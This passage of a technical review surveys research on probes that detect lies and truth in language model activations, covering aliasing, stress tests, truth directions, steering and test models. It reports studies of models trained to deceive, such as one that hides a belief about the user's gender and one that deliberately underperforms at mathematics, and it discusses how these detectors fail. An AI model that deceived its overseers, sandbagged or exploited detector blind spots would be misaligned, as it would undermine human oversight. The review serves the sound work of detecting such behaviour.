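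The mixed probe differs from the ally probe by more than a reversed sign. To recover the secret bit from the prescribed answer, a probe would have to keep the answer for allies and flip it for rivals. No weighted sum of the answer and the user's role can do this, so the mixed probe must be using something else in the activations.

Jayabahu compares ten setups across four model families. Mixed probes scored 1.000 at the final layer in all ten. Eight of the ally-fitted probes scored below 0.2. The other two scored 0.815 and 0.969, both on models that gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. Aliasing can therefore lead a probe to reverse on new data, but doesn't always do so.

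The mixed probes had about twice as many training examples, including labelled rival trials, and Jayabahu did not compare probes trained on equal amounts of data. The experiment therefore shows that a probe can recover the bit, but not how much of the improvement comes from separating the two labels. The answers are also single letters, so it's unclear how well the results carry over to long replies.

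The most important limit is that the system prompt states the bit, so the mixed probe may be detecting a copy of that text rather than anything the model worked out. In a harder version, the model had to infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. A mixed probe on Gemma-2-9B stayed at chance through layer 16 before rising to 1.000. This is evidence against simple copying, but no model lied reliably in this version. Mixed fitting also requires labelled examples of deception, which people may not have for a model they have never caught deceiving them.

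Aliasing occurs in ordinary data too. Probes fitted to simple facts gave reversed scores on negated facts in the early layers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* traces this to a direction that separates true sentences from false ones but swaps the two sides when the sentences contain "not". If the training data has no negated sentences, this direction fits the labels as well as a real truth direction would. At layer 7 it accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance, while a direction unaffected by negation accounted for about 10%. By the middle layers, the direction unaffected by negation had become dominant.

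### Two perfect probes that disagree

Researchers usually test a probe on labelled examples held out from its training data. Jayabahu shows that even a perfect score can leave open what the probe detects. In this experiment, 15 differently worded system prompts told Llama-3.1-8B how to deal with rivals, and the model answered with the bit itself instead of a letter. Jayabahu fitted one probe on ally trials under a reference wording, then compared it with a new probe fitted on ally trials under each of the other 14 wordings.

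Under one of these wordings, both probes were right on every held-out ally trial, where the model was supposed to be honest. On the rival trials, the new probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986, so they ranked the same trials in nearly opposite orders. Probes can evidently agree perfectly on questions that people can check and still disagree severely on the questions they care about.

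Across all the wordings, the new probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials, while the fixed probe never fell below 0.875. But a fixed probe can also do worse than a new one. When Jayabahu applied mixed probes from the version with a stated bit to the version with an inferred bit, their AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while newly fitted probes reached 1.000.

### Lie detectors and role-play

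Jayabahu built one rival feature into the game. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for rival features that published probes already detect. They tested eight probes for truth, lies or deception, including one in both its original form and a version adapted to chat.

They began with role-play, using fifteen prompts that each gave a model a character, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a wizard from Harry Potter. Three models answered questions both in character and as a helpful assistant. The researchers kept only the questions that the assistant got right and the character got wrong, which gave them 8,916 replies. A conspiracy theorist, for instance, claimed that the government had filmed the Moon landing on a secret set.

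In this data, every false reply follows a persona prompt and no true reply does. A probe could score perfectly by detecting only the prompt, so the researchers ran a second test with both the true and the false reply placed after the same persona prompt.

They also built three datasets in which truth is opposed to a specific rival feature:

- **Likelihood.** The model plays a quiz that awards points for wrong answers. After 16 rounds, the wrong answer to the next question is far more likely than the right one.
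- **Persona belief.** The prompt describes a character, Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13. It doesn't require the model to agree with her.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true reply is "(13)", which has the wrong format, and the false reply is "[11]", which has the right one.

The results below are AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the researchers fitted the probe to | Replies under their own prompts | Both replies under the persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
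|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts, as bare statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| Simple facts, in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions, logistic regression | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Honest and untruthful instructions, PCA | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Stories in which characters lie or tell the truth | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
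| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the system prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| "Yes" and "No" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Simple facts plus orders to answer wrongly (the new probe) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

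Six of the nine earlier probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on replies under their own prompts. Someone comparing them on this data without labels would probably have found considerable agreement and been reassured that they worked. Under a shared persona prompt, however, the same six scored between 0.33 and 0.90. On the compliance dataset, every earlier probe except one scored below chance, and the exception ranked replies backwards on two of the other tests.

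These failures can't come only from scoring text the model would not have written in that context. As a control, von Klinski and colleagues put both replies after the ordinary assistant prompt, and the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.99, compared with 0.33 under the persona prompt.

The new probe uses the same kind of simple facts as the chat version in the second row, but adds training prompts that order the model to answer "No" to every question. The correct answer in these prompts is "Yes", which the researchers label as honest. Other added prompts swap "Yes" and "No". The honest answer in all these examples is therefore both disobedient and unlikely. Without them, the probe scored 0.11 on compliance instead of 1.00.

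The perfect scores on likelihood and compliance aren't very surprising, since the researchers designed the training data to separate these features from truth. The role-play results are stronger evidence, because the training data contained no flat-earthers or wizards. The new probe's average was also at least 0.90 in both role-play tests on two Gemma models. It still did poorly on some fictional characters, scoring only 0.69 for the wizard on Gemma 3 27B under the shared persona prompt.

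There are probably more rival features to find. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three special datasets but only 0.17 when both replies followed the persona prompt, so something other than the three known rivals must have caused the low score.

The researchers' choice of questions also leaves one case of aliasing. They define a lie as a reply that contradicts what the model says as a helpful assistant, and they removed every question that the assistant got wrong. On the remaining questions, "true" and "what the assistant would normally say" are the same label, so the new probe could be detecting either one. The two differ when the assistant's normal answers are wrong, which is when people would most want a probe to help.

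Role-play had less effect on truth probes in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026). The paper scored false beliefs from the eras of historical figures such as Darwin, using a scale where the average false statement is 0 and the average true statement is 1. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B to play these figures raised the scores of their false beliefs by only 0.05, while fine-tuning that made the model broadly harmful raised the scores of false statements about historical atrocities by 0.28.

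Von Klinski and colleagues point out that Sturgeon and colleagues put these statements in the user's message instead of having the model produce them. This may matter, but Sturgeon and colleagues report similar results when the statements are in the model's own turn. They measured how far the scores of false statements moved, which is a different test from ranking true and false replies when the prompt favours the false one. They acknowledge that their probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

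### One truth direction or several

Training a probe on easy questions would be safer if models used one truth direction for everything, because the direction that worked for capital cities would also be the right one for suspicious logs. Some results support the idea of a single direction. Bao and colleagues found that probes fitted to simple facts generally had a higher AUROC on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, than probes fitted to MMLU itself.

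Other results suggest several directions. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes often fail on tasks they weren't fitted to, and that most pairs of probes have a cosine similarity below 0.5. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, a probe fitted to statements about how many of two cities are in a country scored only 0.57 on lists of five cities. A probe fitted to the longer lists scored 0.82, so the first probe missed available information.

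Probe directions also depend on the prompt. In the same paper, probes fitted to bare factual statements were almost at right angles to probes fitted after the question "Is the following correct?" Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how wording affects directions for a different concept, whether a model recognises that someone is testing it. Directions from the same wording but different items had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different wordings averaged about 0.37. Researchers often build truth directions the same way, but Noël did not test them.

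Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both sides are partly right because a model has some directions that work for nearly every kind of truth, some that work for only one, and many in between. On Llama 3.3 70B, probes fitted to any one of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) worked well on the other four. They did little better than chance when the model changed its answer to please a user, with an AUROC of about 0.55. A single probe fitted to all the datasets together did well on all of them. After removing the general directions, the researchers still found others that worked for one kind of truth and were close to chance elsewhere.

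This seems the best explanation of the conflicting results. Poor transfer between two probes doesn't prove that no general direction exists, because fitting on a narrow dataset may simply fail to find it. Low cosine similarity is also weaker evidence than it looks. Activations vary along relatively few directions, so two probes can have very different weights and still give similar scores. Ying and colleagues therefore use a weighted version:

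$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the two probes' weights and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity.

The formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so it measures their agreement and needs no labels. This agreement predicted accuracy almost perfectly. But in each comparison, one of the two probes had been fitted to labels from the test dataset and was nearly perfect there, so agreeing with that probe was almost the same as agreeing with the labels. The result doesn't show that agreement predicts accuracy when neither probe has learned from labels of that kind.

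The general direction is also hard to interpret, because its meaning depends on what the researchers count as a lie. In one of Ying and colleagues' datasets, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest. The user then expects false statements, so the researchers label true statements as lies. Von Klinski and colleagues, by contrast, label a correct answer as honest even when the prompt demands a wrong one. Each group's linear probe did well on that group's labels. A direction that works on all of Ying and colleagues' datasets can't just be tracking literal truth, since it has to rank true statements lower than false ones in the dataset where the model pretends to be dishonest.

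Even a good general direction may not stay valid throughout a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that information a model represents as factual at the start can be represented as non-factual by the end. The changes mostly affect information about the conversation's topic, while generic facts stay largely the same. A probe tested halfway through could therefore still classify statements about capital cities correctly even though its outputs on the conversation's topic had reversed. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) finds that added context changes the angle and size of truth directions by amounts that depend on the layer. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that even context irrelevant to a statement's truth often shifts a probe's output.

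### Different algorithms, shared errors

Von Klinski and colleagues tested probes built in very different ways. One used logistic regression on 129,776 training replies. Another subtracted the activation for "yes" from the activation for "no" after a single question. On the compliance dataset these two scored 0.03 and 0.05, which means that both ranked almost every false reply above almost every true one. With suitable thresholds, they would have agreed on most replies and been wrong about them.

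Changing the algorithm did little to prevent this failure, but adding training examples that separated truth from compliance removed it. Results also depend on the model, so a measurement of how often two probes share errors on one model may not apply to another. On Gemma 3 27B, for example, the probe trained on 129,776 replies scored 0.99 on compliance.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured which design choices matter most for deception probes. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect whether a reply came after an instruction to be honest or an instruction to be deceptive, using the same replies for both. The wording of the two instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, the choice of layer 2.7%, and the set of facts in the replies 2.5%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the wording explained 71.0%. Two probes trained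 with the same pair of instructions are thus likely to have similar weaknesses, even if they use different facts and layers.

Unlike a supervised probe, CCS doesn't fit its direction to labels. Mallen and colleagues found that supervised probes from late layers sometimes followed Bob's wrong answers, but CCS rarely did. Disagreement between the two could reveal that the supervised probe had learned to predict the model's output.

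But CCS usually depends on the same activations and prompts as the supervised probe, and often on the same labels to decide which end of its direction means "true". In Jayabahu's game, a CCS probe could reach a low loss by following either the secret bit or the prescribed answer, and labels from ally trials would not show which it had found. Both kinds of probe can also follow the same salient feature, as happened with political leaning in Canavan and colleagues' experiments.

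Mallen and colleagues also found that CCS worked best when they fitted it to the same easy, trusted questions that a supervised probe would use. It then recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard questions. Fitting it to all the questions is the main attraction of a method that needs no labels, but CCS recovered only 15% when they did this.

As the earlier calculation with shared errors showed, a lower agreement rate can be stronger evidence that the methods work. The disagreements can also help people find the cases that need checking. If truth and compliance match on 800 of 1,000 logs, a perfect truth probe and a perfect compliance probe will disagree on the other 200, which are the ones that need a closer look. Two perfect compliance probes would agree on all 1,000, so comparing them wouldn't identify those 200. Mallen and colleagues similarly argue that a new method can be useful even if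 it's no more accurate than existing ones, as long as it makes different mistakes. A supervised probe is therefore most useful for checking CCS when its training labels separate truth from the feature that CCS may have found.

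## Comparing probes with the model's own answers

CCS and supervised probes both read activations, which contain information about the answer the model is going to give. A probe can therefore match the model's own answer simply by predicting it. This makes the answer a less independent check on the probes than it seems, even though it is text and requires no fitting.

Call a probe that does only this an answer probe, and call a probe that detects what the model represents as true a truth probe. If both worked perfectly, they would produce these results:

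| The model | Truth probe | Answer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: answers with what it represents as true | Agrees with the answer | Agrees with the answer |
| Misleading: answers with the opposite | Disagrees with the answer | Agrees with the answer |

When the model is honest, both probes agree with its answers, so the comparison can't tell them apart. When the model is misleading, only the truth probe disagrees with its answers, so someone who trusted probes for matching those answers would choose the useless probe over the truth probe.

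Disagreement is ambiguous too, because real probes make mistakes. Suppose a probe matches the model's answers on 950 of 1,000 logs. The probe might track the truth perfectly while the model misleads on the other 50. The model might instead be honest, and the truth probe wrong on those 50. Or the probe might predict the model's answers rather than the truth, and have mispredicted 50 of them. Without labels, nobody can tell which explanation is right, or whether to believe the probe or the answer on any of the 50 logs.

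A probe could realistically detect the model's answer rather than the truth. Jayabahu's ally-fitted probes mostly followed the prescribed answer once the model began to lie. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* found that, in every model tested on unsolvable mathematics problems, the model's final answer about solvability was easier to decode than whether the problem was solvable.

### How the 2023 disagreements broke down

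By 2023, several papers had found that probes were slightly more accurate than models' answers, and some researchers took this as a sign that models lie. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) tested that interpretation on two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. It used general yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), science exam questions (SciQ) and short factual claims (CREAK), all with known answers.

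| Questions | Model | Model's answers | Supervised probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8% | 62.9% | No gain |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1% | 63.5% | No gain |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

The gap between two methods' accuracies is the minimum rate at which they disagree. For instance, GPT-J and its probe must have disagreed on at least 20.6% of the CREAK claims. But the gap doesn't show what kind of disagreement it was, so Liu and colleagues looked at how confident each method was on each question.

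"Cognitive Dissonance" (Liu et al., 2023) describes three kinds of disagreement between a probe and the model's own answers. In "deception", which the paper puts in quotation marks, both methods are confident, but the probe is right and the answer is wrong. The paper treats this pattern as necessary for a lie but not sufficient. In confabulation, the answer is confidently wrong while the probe is unsure. In heterogeneity, the two methods do well on different questions.

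Most disagreements were confabulation or heterogeneity. On BoolQ and SciQ, the model's answer and the probe rarely contradicted each other confidently, and the answer was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Only CREAK had a significant number of "deception" cases, and the probe also made many errors there.

Liu and colleagues attribute most of the probes' advantage to calibration. When a calibrated method gives answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are right. The probes were well calibrated on all three datasets, while the models' answers were poorly calibrated on BoolQ and CREAK. This may be because the probe had learned from many labelled examples of the task, while the model had seen none. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its own answers beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead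 on BoolQ. In a talk on *Cognitive Dissonance*, Casper said that the fine-tuned model also did better than probes that used a contrast-consistency objective.

A probe that scores five points higher than the model's own answers may therefore just be a different predictor with different strengths, and may not have found the 5% of questions on which the model hides the truth. The combined method supports this explanation. It takes a weighted average of the probabilities from the probe and the answers, with the weight chosen on 500 labelled examples, and it beat the probe in four of six cases. It could not have done so if the probe already contained all the information in the answers.

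The study is old, and its models were weak. Their answers on CREAK were barely better than guessing, and Liu and colleagues suspect that a better prompt would have changed the pattern of disagreements there.

### Thresholds that look like hidden knowledge

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* later traced one cause of such disagreements to the model's threshold for answering "yes". Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" to all 1,200 logic questions, although a probe could find most of the right answers in its activations. Most of this information was also in the model's output. The difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887, against 0.964 for the probe. The difference favoured "yes" on every question, but tended to be larger when "yes" was correct. Moving the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without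 using the activations. On the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's advantage in AUROC shrank to 0.008.

The paper distinguishes this problem, miscalibration, from concealment, in which a probe can detect the right answer but the output probabilities contain no information about it. If neither the probe nor the probabilities do much better than chance, there may be nothing to detect. For example, when the same model had to work out where an ant would end up after four to six moves on a grid, the AUROC was 0.58 for the probe and 0.54 for the output probabilities.

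Sorting cases in this way requires labels. Without them, researchers can still avoid mistaking a bad threshold for hidden knowledge by comparing a probe with the model's log-probabilities instead of its written answer.

The results for the 4-billion-parameter version show what agreement was worth in a case where people do have labels. The model answered 82 of the 1,200 questions wrongly. The probe was right on 63.4% of those 82 and on 95.0% of all the questions, which implies roughly these counts:

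| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe right | 1,088 | 52 |
| Probe wrong | 30 | 30 |

The two methods agreed on 1,118 questions, and 97.3% of the agreed verdicts were right, which is better than either method alone. But both methods were wrong on the other 30. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only about 4 questions, and 99.6% of agreed verdicts would have been right. On the 82 questions where they disagreed, the probe was right 63% of the time.

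### Test models with verified beliefs

Neither Liu and colleagues nor the researchers who used the logic questions tried to make their models misleading. Testing the second row of the first table requires a model that represents one thing as true and says another, and such models are hard to find. If researchers train a model to say that the sky is green, it may be lying, it may have come to represent the sky as green, or it may have learned to give that reply automatically. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of existing test models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

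They therefore trained 13 new ones, based on two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models that write out their reasoning before they reply. Each has a hidden behaviour that it mentions in its reasoning but denies in its reply. One, for example, treats the user as a woman. It uses feminine word endings when translating a sentence about going to the bakery into French, but answers no when the user asks whether it knows their gender.

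Cooney and colleagues kept only responses whose reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. Because they had trained the models on written reasoning, which might not reflect what the models compute, they also tested some of the beliefs on new kinds of tasks. Models with a belief about gender acted on it in 60% of cases with one base model and 78% with the other. Models trained to deliberately do badly at mathematics reasoned about doing so on 94% of new problems.

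The table shows each detector's median balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest replies, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

| Detector | Lies that a prompt asked for | Lies that training produced |
|---|---|---|
| Probe fitted to honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Log-probabilities of answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

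When a detector misses a lie, its result in effect agrees with the model's reply. Two of these three detectors were close to useless on models that really were misleading, so the lack of a flag was little reason to trust a reply. Thresholds explain part of the decline here too. Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained models, which means they scored lies above honest replies more often than not, but the researchers had set the thresholds to flag only 1% of ordinary replies.

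A language model that judged the written reasoning did much better, at 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues had selected responses whose reasoning revealed the belief. They describe the difficulty as circular, because proving that a model believes something other than what it says already requires a way to detect the lie. The results therefore provide little evidence about lies that leave no trace anywhere. The researchers also didn't train any model to evade the detectors, which would presumably have made the detectors perform worse.

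### Is there one belief to detect?

The first table is also based on the assumption that a model has a single view of each question, which its answers either express or hide. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this assumption from behaviour alone. They took 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which way a social science experiment came out. They asked a model 16 questions about each case. Some called for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet at given odds.

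Their statistical model gives each case one hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, and assumes that all 16 answers depend on it. For a yes-or-no decision $j$, the rule is

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(z)$$

where $\text{logit}(z)$ is the logarithm of the odds $z/(1-z)$, and $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ are constants for that question. A higher $z$ can only make a "yes" more likely. Smolin and Wilder estimated $z$ from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Weaker models were much less predictable. With the best models, one stated probability was enough to recover over 90% of the predictive performance.

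This is good evidence that a strong model's answers have a common source, which gives us more reason to look for that source with a probe, but it isn't evidence that the source is what the model represents as true. A model that consistently played a character or misled people about a patient could also give 16 answers that fit a single number. $z$ also isn't a fixed property of the model. When Smolin and Wilder let two models reason several times about the same case, about half the variation in the stated probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning the model had written.

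Two different beliefs can also produce the same answer. Someone who has seen one head in two coin tosses and someone who has seen 20 in 40 might both put the chance of heads at 50%. If each then sees one more head, a standard Bayesian rule moves the first estimate to 60% and the second to only 51%. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for this difference in language models. They gave a model the same 64 tosses either as a list or as a count of heads and tails. They picked cases where the model's two estimates were within 0.02 of each other, then added the same 16 new tosses to both versions.

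An ideal observer would move the estimate based on the summary and the estimate based on the list equally. In five of the six models that the researchers ran themselves, one estimate moved 1.6 to 2.5 times as far as the other. The summary-based estimate usually moved further, but in one model the list-based estimate did. Bigger models were no closer to the ideal, even at 397 billion parameters. The difference mostly disappeared in models that reasoned first and wrote down the counts.

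Li and colleagues also found that a model's answer can depend on how one asks for it. After a list of 64 coin tosses, the probability Llama-3.1-8B gave to heads on the next toss rose and fell with the share of heads in the list, but its stated estimate of how many of the next 100 tosses would be heads hardly changed. A probe that agreed with one of these answers would often have disagreed with the other. This fits with Smolin and Wilder's finding that a single degree of belief describes weaker models poorly.

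Actions are another kind of answer, and they can part company with what a probe decodes. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, move through a small maze drawn in text, where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Their probes decoded where the model represented itself as being, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. From its moves, they also estimated how much it valued each position. The belief–action gap for a move $a$ is

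$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}\,[g(a')] - \mathbb{E}\,[g(a)]$$

where $g(a)$ is the estimated value of the position that the move leads to, and the average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over the positions that the probes consider possible. The gap is zero if the model makes the best move according to its decoded beliefs.

Over 3,194 decisions, the gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The decoded beliefs, however, became less accurate. On maze states that the probes had not been fitted to, they found the exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after it. So a probe can agree more closely with a model's behaviour while becoming less accurate.

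Okcu and colleagues also describe three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it. So even when the probe and the model's answer are both correct, the model's action may not match them. The size of the gap is a rough estimate, because the estimated values predicted only 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions.

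### Contexts that move probes and answers together

A truth probe would be most useful if it stayed accurate when a prompt led the model to answer incorrectly. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* tested this in Gemma 3 27B, using a direction that separated correct from incorrect answers to factual questions. When a prompt declared that it was "opposite day", the accuracy of the model's own answers to such questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, and incorrect answers now scored as more factual than correct ones along that direction. The direction may all along have represented which answer the model was supposed to give, rather than which answer was true.

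Adding opposite-day examples with correct labels to the training data produced a direction that still worked despite this trick, but it failed in longer conversations. In one, the model appears to speak about the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. The model's accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to 0%, and the improved direction also reversed on these questions. CCS probes usually did worse than chance on questions about a conversation's topic. Someone who compared the direction with the model's answers at the start and end of the conversation could have found good agreement both times, even though the verdicts had reversed.

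When the text had two copies of the model argue about whether they were conscious, the probe's readings switched back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. The researchers think the model was playing a role and its underlying knowledge had not changed. If so, the probe's agreement with the model's answers would be misleading. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports a similar pattern in ordinary question answering. In dialogues with Qwen2.5-7B, a fixed probe's reading moved with the answer the model kept.

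Even meaningless context can shift a probe's output. Schouten and colleagues measured how far the output moved when they put a relevant premise, an unrelated premise, or a premise with its letters scrambled into nonsense before each statement. On school science questions, with a logistic regression probe trained without premises on Llama-2-7b, nonsense shifted the output 1.04 times as far as a relevant premise did. For the probabilities that the model itself gave to "correct" and "incorrect", the ratio was 0.96. Training the probe on statements with premises roughly halved its ratio, but nonsense still shifted its output. Schouten and colleagues conclude that current truth probes don't justify describing a model as believing something.

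### When both are sincerely wrong

A model may also represent a falsehood as true and answer honestly. If an attacker disguises the theft of files as a nightly backup, the model may represent the commands as a backup and say so. A probe that perfectly reads what the model represents as true will agree with that answer, and both will be wrong. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) and *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) found that models trained on documents asserting a falsehood often answer as if it were true and show little internal sign of treating it as false. This training works less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge about the world.

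Suppose that what a model represents as true is correct for 90% of 1,000 logs, the model always answers honestly, and the probe detects what the model represents as true without error. The probe and the answers then agree on all 1,000 logs and are wrong about 100 of them. Each shared verdict has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1, or 9, the same as for the answer alone. Agreement between two independent methods with the same accuracy would have a likelihood ratio of 81.

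In this case the probe has correctly detected what the model represents, so improving it wouldn't help. Looking for signs of lying wouldn't help either, because the model isn't lying. To find the 100 errors, people need information that doesn't come from this model, such as a record of where the files went. A second model may provide some, but Kim and colleagues found that different models often make the same mistakes.

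## Steering as causal evidence

The comparisons so far have all been between different readings of a model. Steering provides further evidence, because if pushing the model's activations along a direction reliably changes its answers, the rest of the model must also respond to that direction.

Two probes can agree because both have picked up a pattern the model ignores, as Ghosh's truth probes mostly seem to have done. Steering can rule this out, but it's less clear whether it can rule out that the probes have picked up a feature other than truth that the model does use.

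### The operation and its controls

To compare directions across models, Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, scale each push to the length of the activation:

$$h' = h + a\,\lVert h \rVert\, w$$

where $w$ is a direction of length 1, $\lVert h \rVert$ is the length of the activation, and $a$ is the strength of the push as a fraction of that length. The scaling is necessary because activations differ enormously in size. At the layers they studied, a typical activation has a length of about 10 in Llama-3.1-8B and about 40,000 in Gemma-3-12B.

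Steering hard enough in any direction will change some answers, so steering experiments need random directions as a control. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) steered Llama-3.1-70B on a small set of cases where it had made something up without being told to deceive. Steering against two different deception directions turned 97% and 86% of these replies honest. Random directions of the same strength turned 35% of them honest, so over a third of the apparent success didn't require a deception direction.

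Directions can also differ in how much they disturb the model in general. Sadeghi and Becker measure this side effect on a set $N$ of neutral sentences from Wikipedia:

$$K = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} \text{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\Vert\, p_T(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $p_0$ and $p_T$ are the model's probabilities for the next token without and with steering, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart they are. They then compare all directions at strengths that give the same small $K$, so that no direction does better just because it changes the model's predictions more. Directions matched this way on neutral text may still disrupt the model by different amounts on the questions of interest.

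One of their results shows how, without these controls, steering could seem to recover latent knowledge. They steered three models toward "I don't know" on trivia questions, including some that a model had answered wrongly but could answer correctly on another try. Steering turned 11%, 3% and 3% of these wrong answers into correct ones, while random directions with the same side effect corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. There were only 33 to 71 such questions per model, so chance could easily produce these differences.

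### Early results with the difference of means

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) steered a limited number of attention heads, which move information between a model's tokens. According to a forum summary of the paper, probes on certain heads had reached over 83% accuracy on TruthfulQA, while the model's own answers were right about 30% of the time. Shifting the activations along the difference between the class means raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, from 32.5% to 65.1%, but made it somewhat less helpful. Sadeghi and Becker cite this work as early evidence that the mean difference can steer better than a trained probe's direction.

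Marks and Tegmark measured the gap between the two more directly. They gave Llama-2 models claims about what Spanish words mean and steered at the end of each claim, before the model answered "TRUE" or "FALSE". On their scale, 0 means that steering had no effect, and 1 means that the model called false claims true as confidently as it normally does true ones (or the reverse). These are the results for the 13-billion-parameter model:

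| Text used to find the direction | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Statements about cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| The same statements and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| The same statements and their negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| The same statements and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
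| Likely and unlikely text, neither true nor false | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The truth probes in the first five rows classified the Spanish claims about equally well, so their accuracy did not predict how differently they would steer. The difference of means steered best in seven of eight conditions across the two larger models. The gap was much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, where logistic regression on the cities data was slightly better at making the model treat true claims as false.

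Mallen and colleagues also found that the difference of means had the most causal influence on the output of their quirky models. But its influence was fairly small in the middle layers, where it worked best as a probe.

### Why the best probe steers poorly

Sadeghi and Becker studied a whole family of directions between a probe and the mean difference:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

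Here $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the mean activations of true and false statements, $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the activations within each class, and $I$ is the identity matrix. When $\lambda$ is very large, the covariance has little effect and $w_\lambda$ points along the mean difference. As $\lambda$ shrinks, $w_\lambda$ turns toward the covariance-adjusted discriminant, the direction that best separates the classes relative to their spread.

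A direction that works well for a probe may work poorly for steering. In logistic regression, for example, the probe's direction is tilted away from the difference between the average activations of true and false statements, which keeps other properties of the statements from interfering. The best probe therefore gives little weight to parts of the activation that vary a lot within each class, even if true and false statements differ there on average. Steering has to change a false statement's activation so that later layers treat the statement as true, and those layers may use the parts that the probe mostly ignores.

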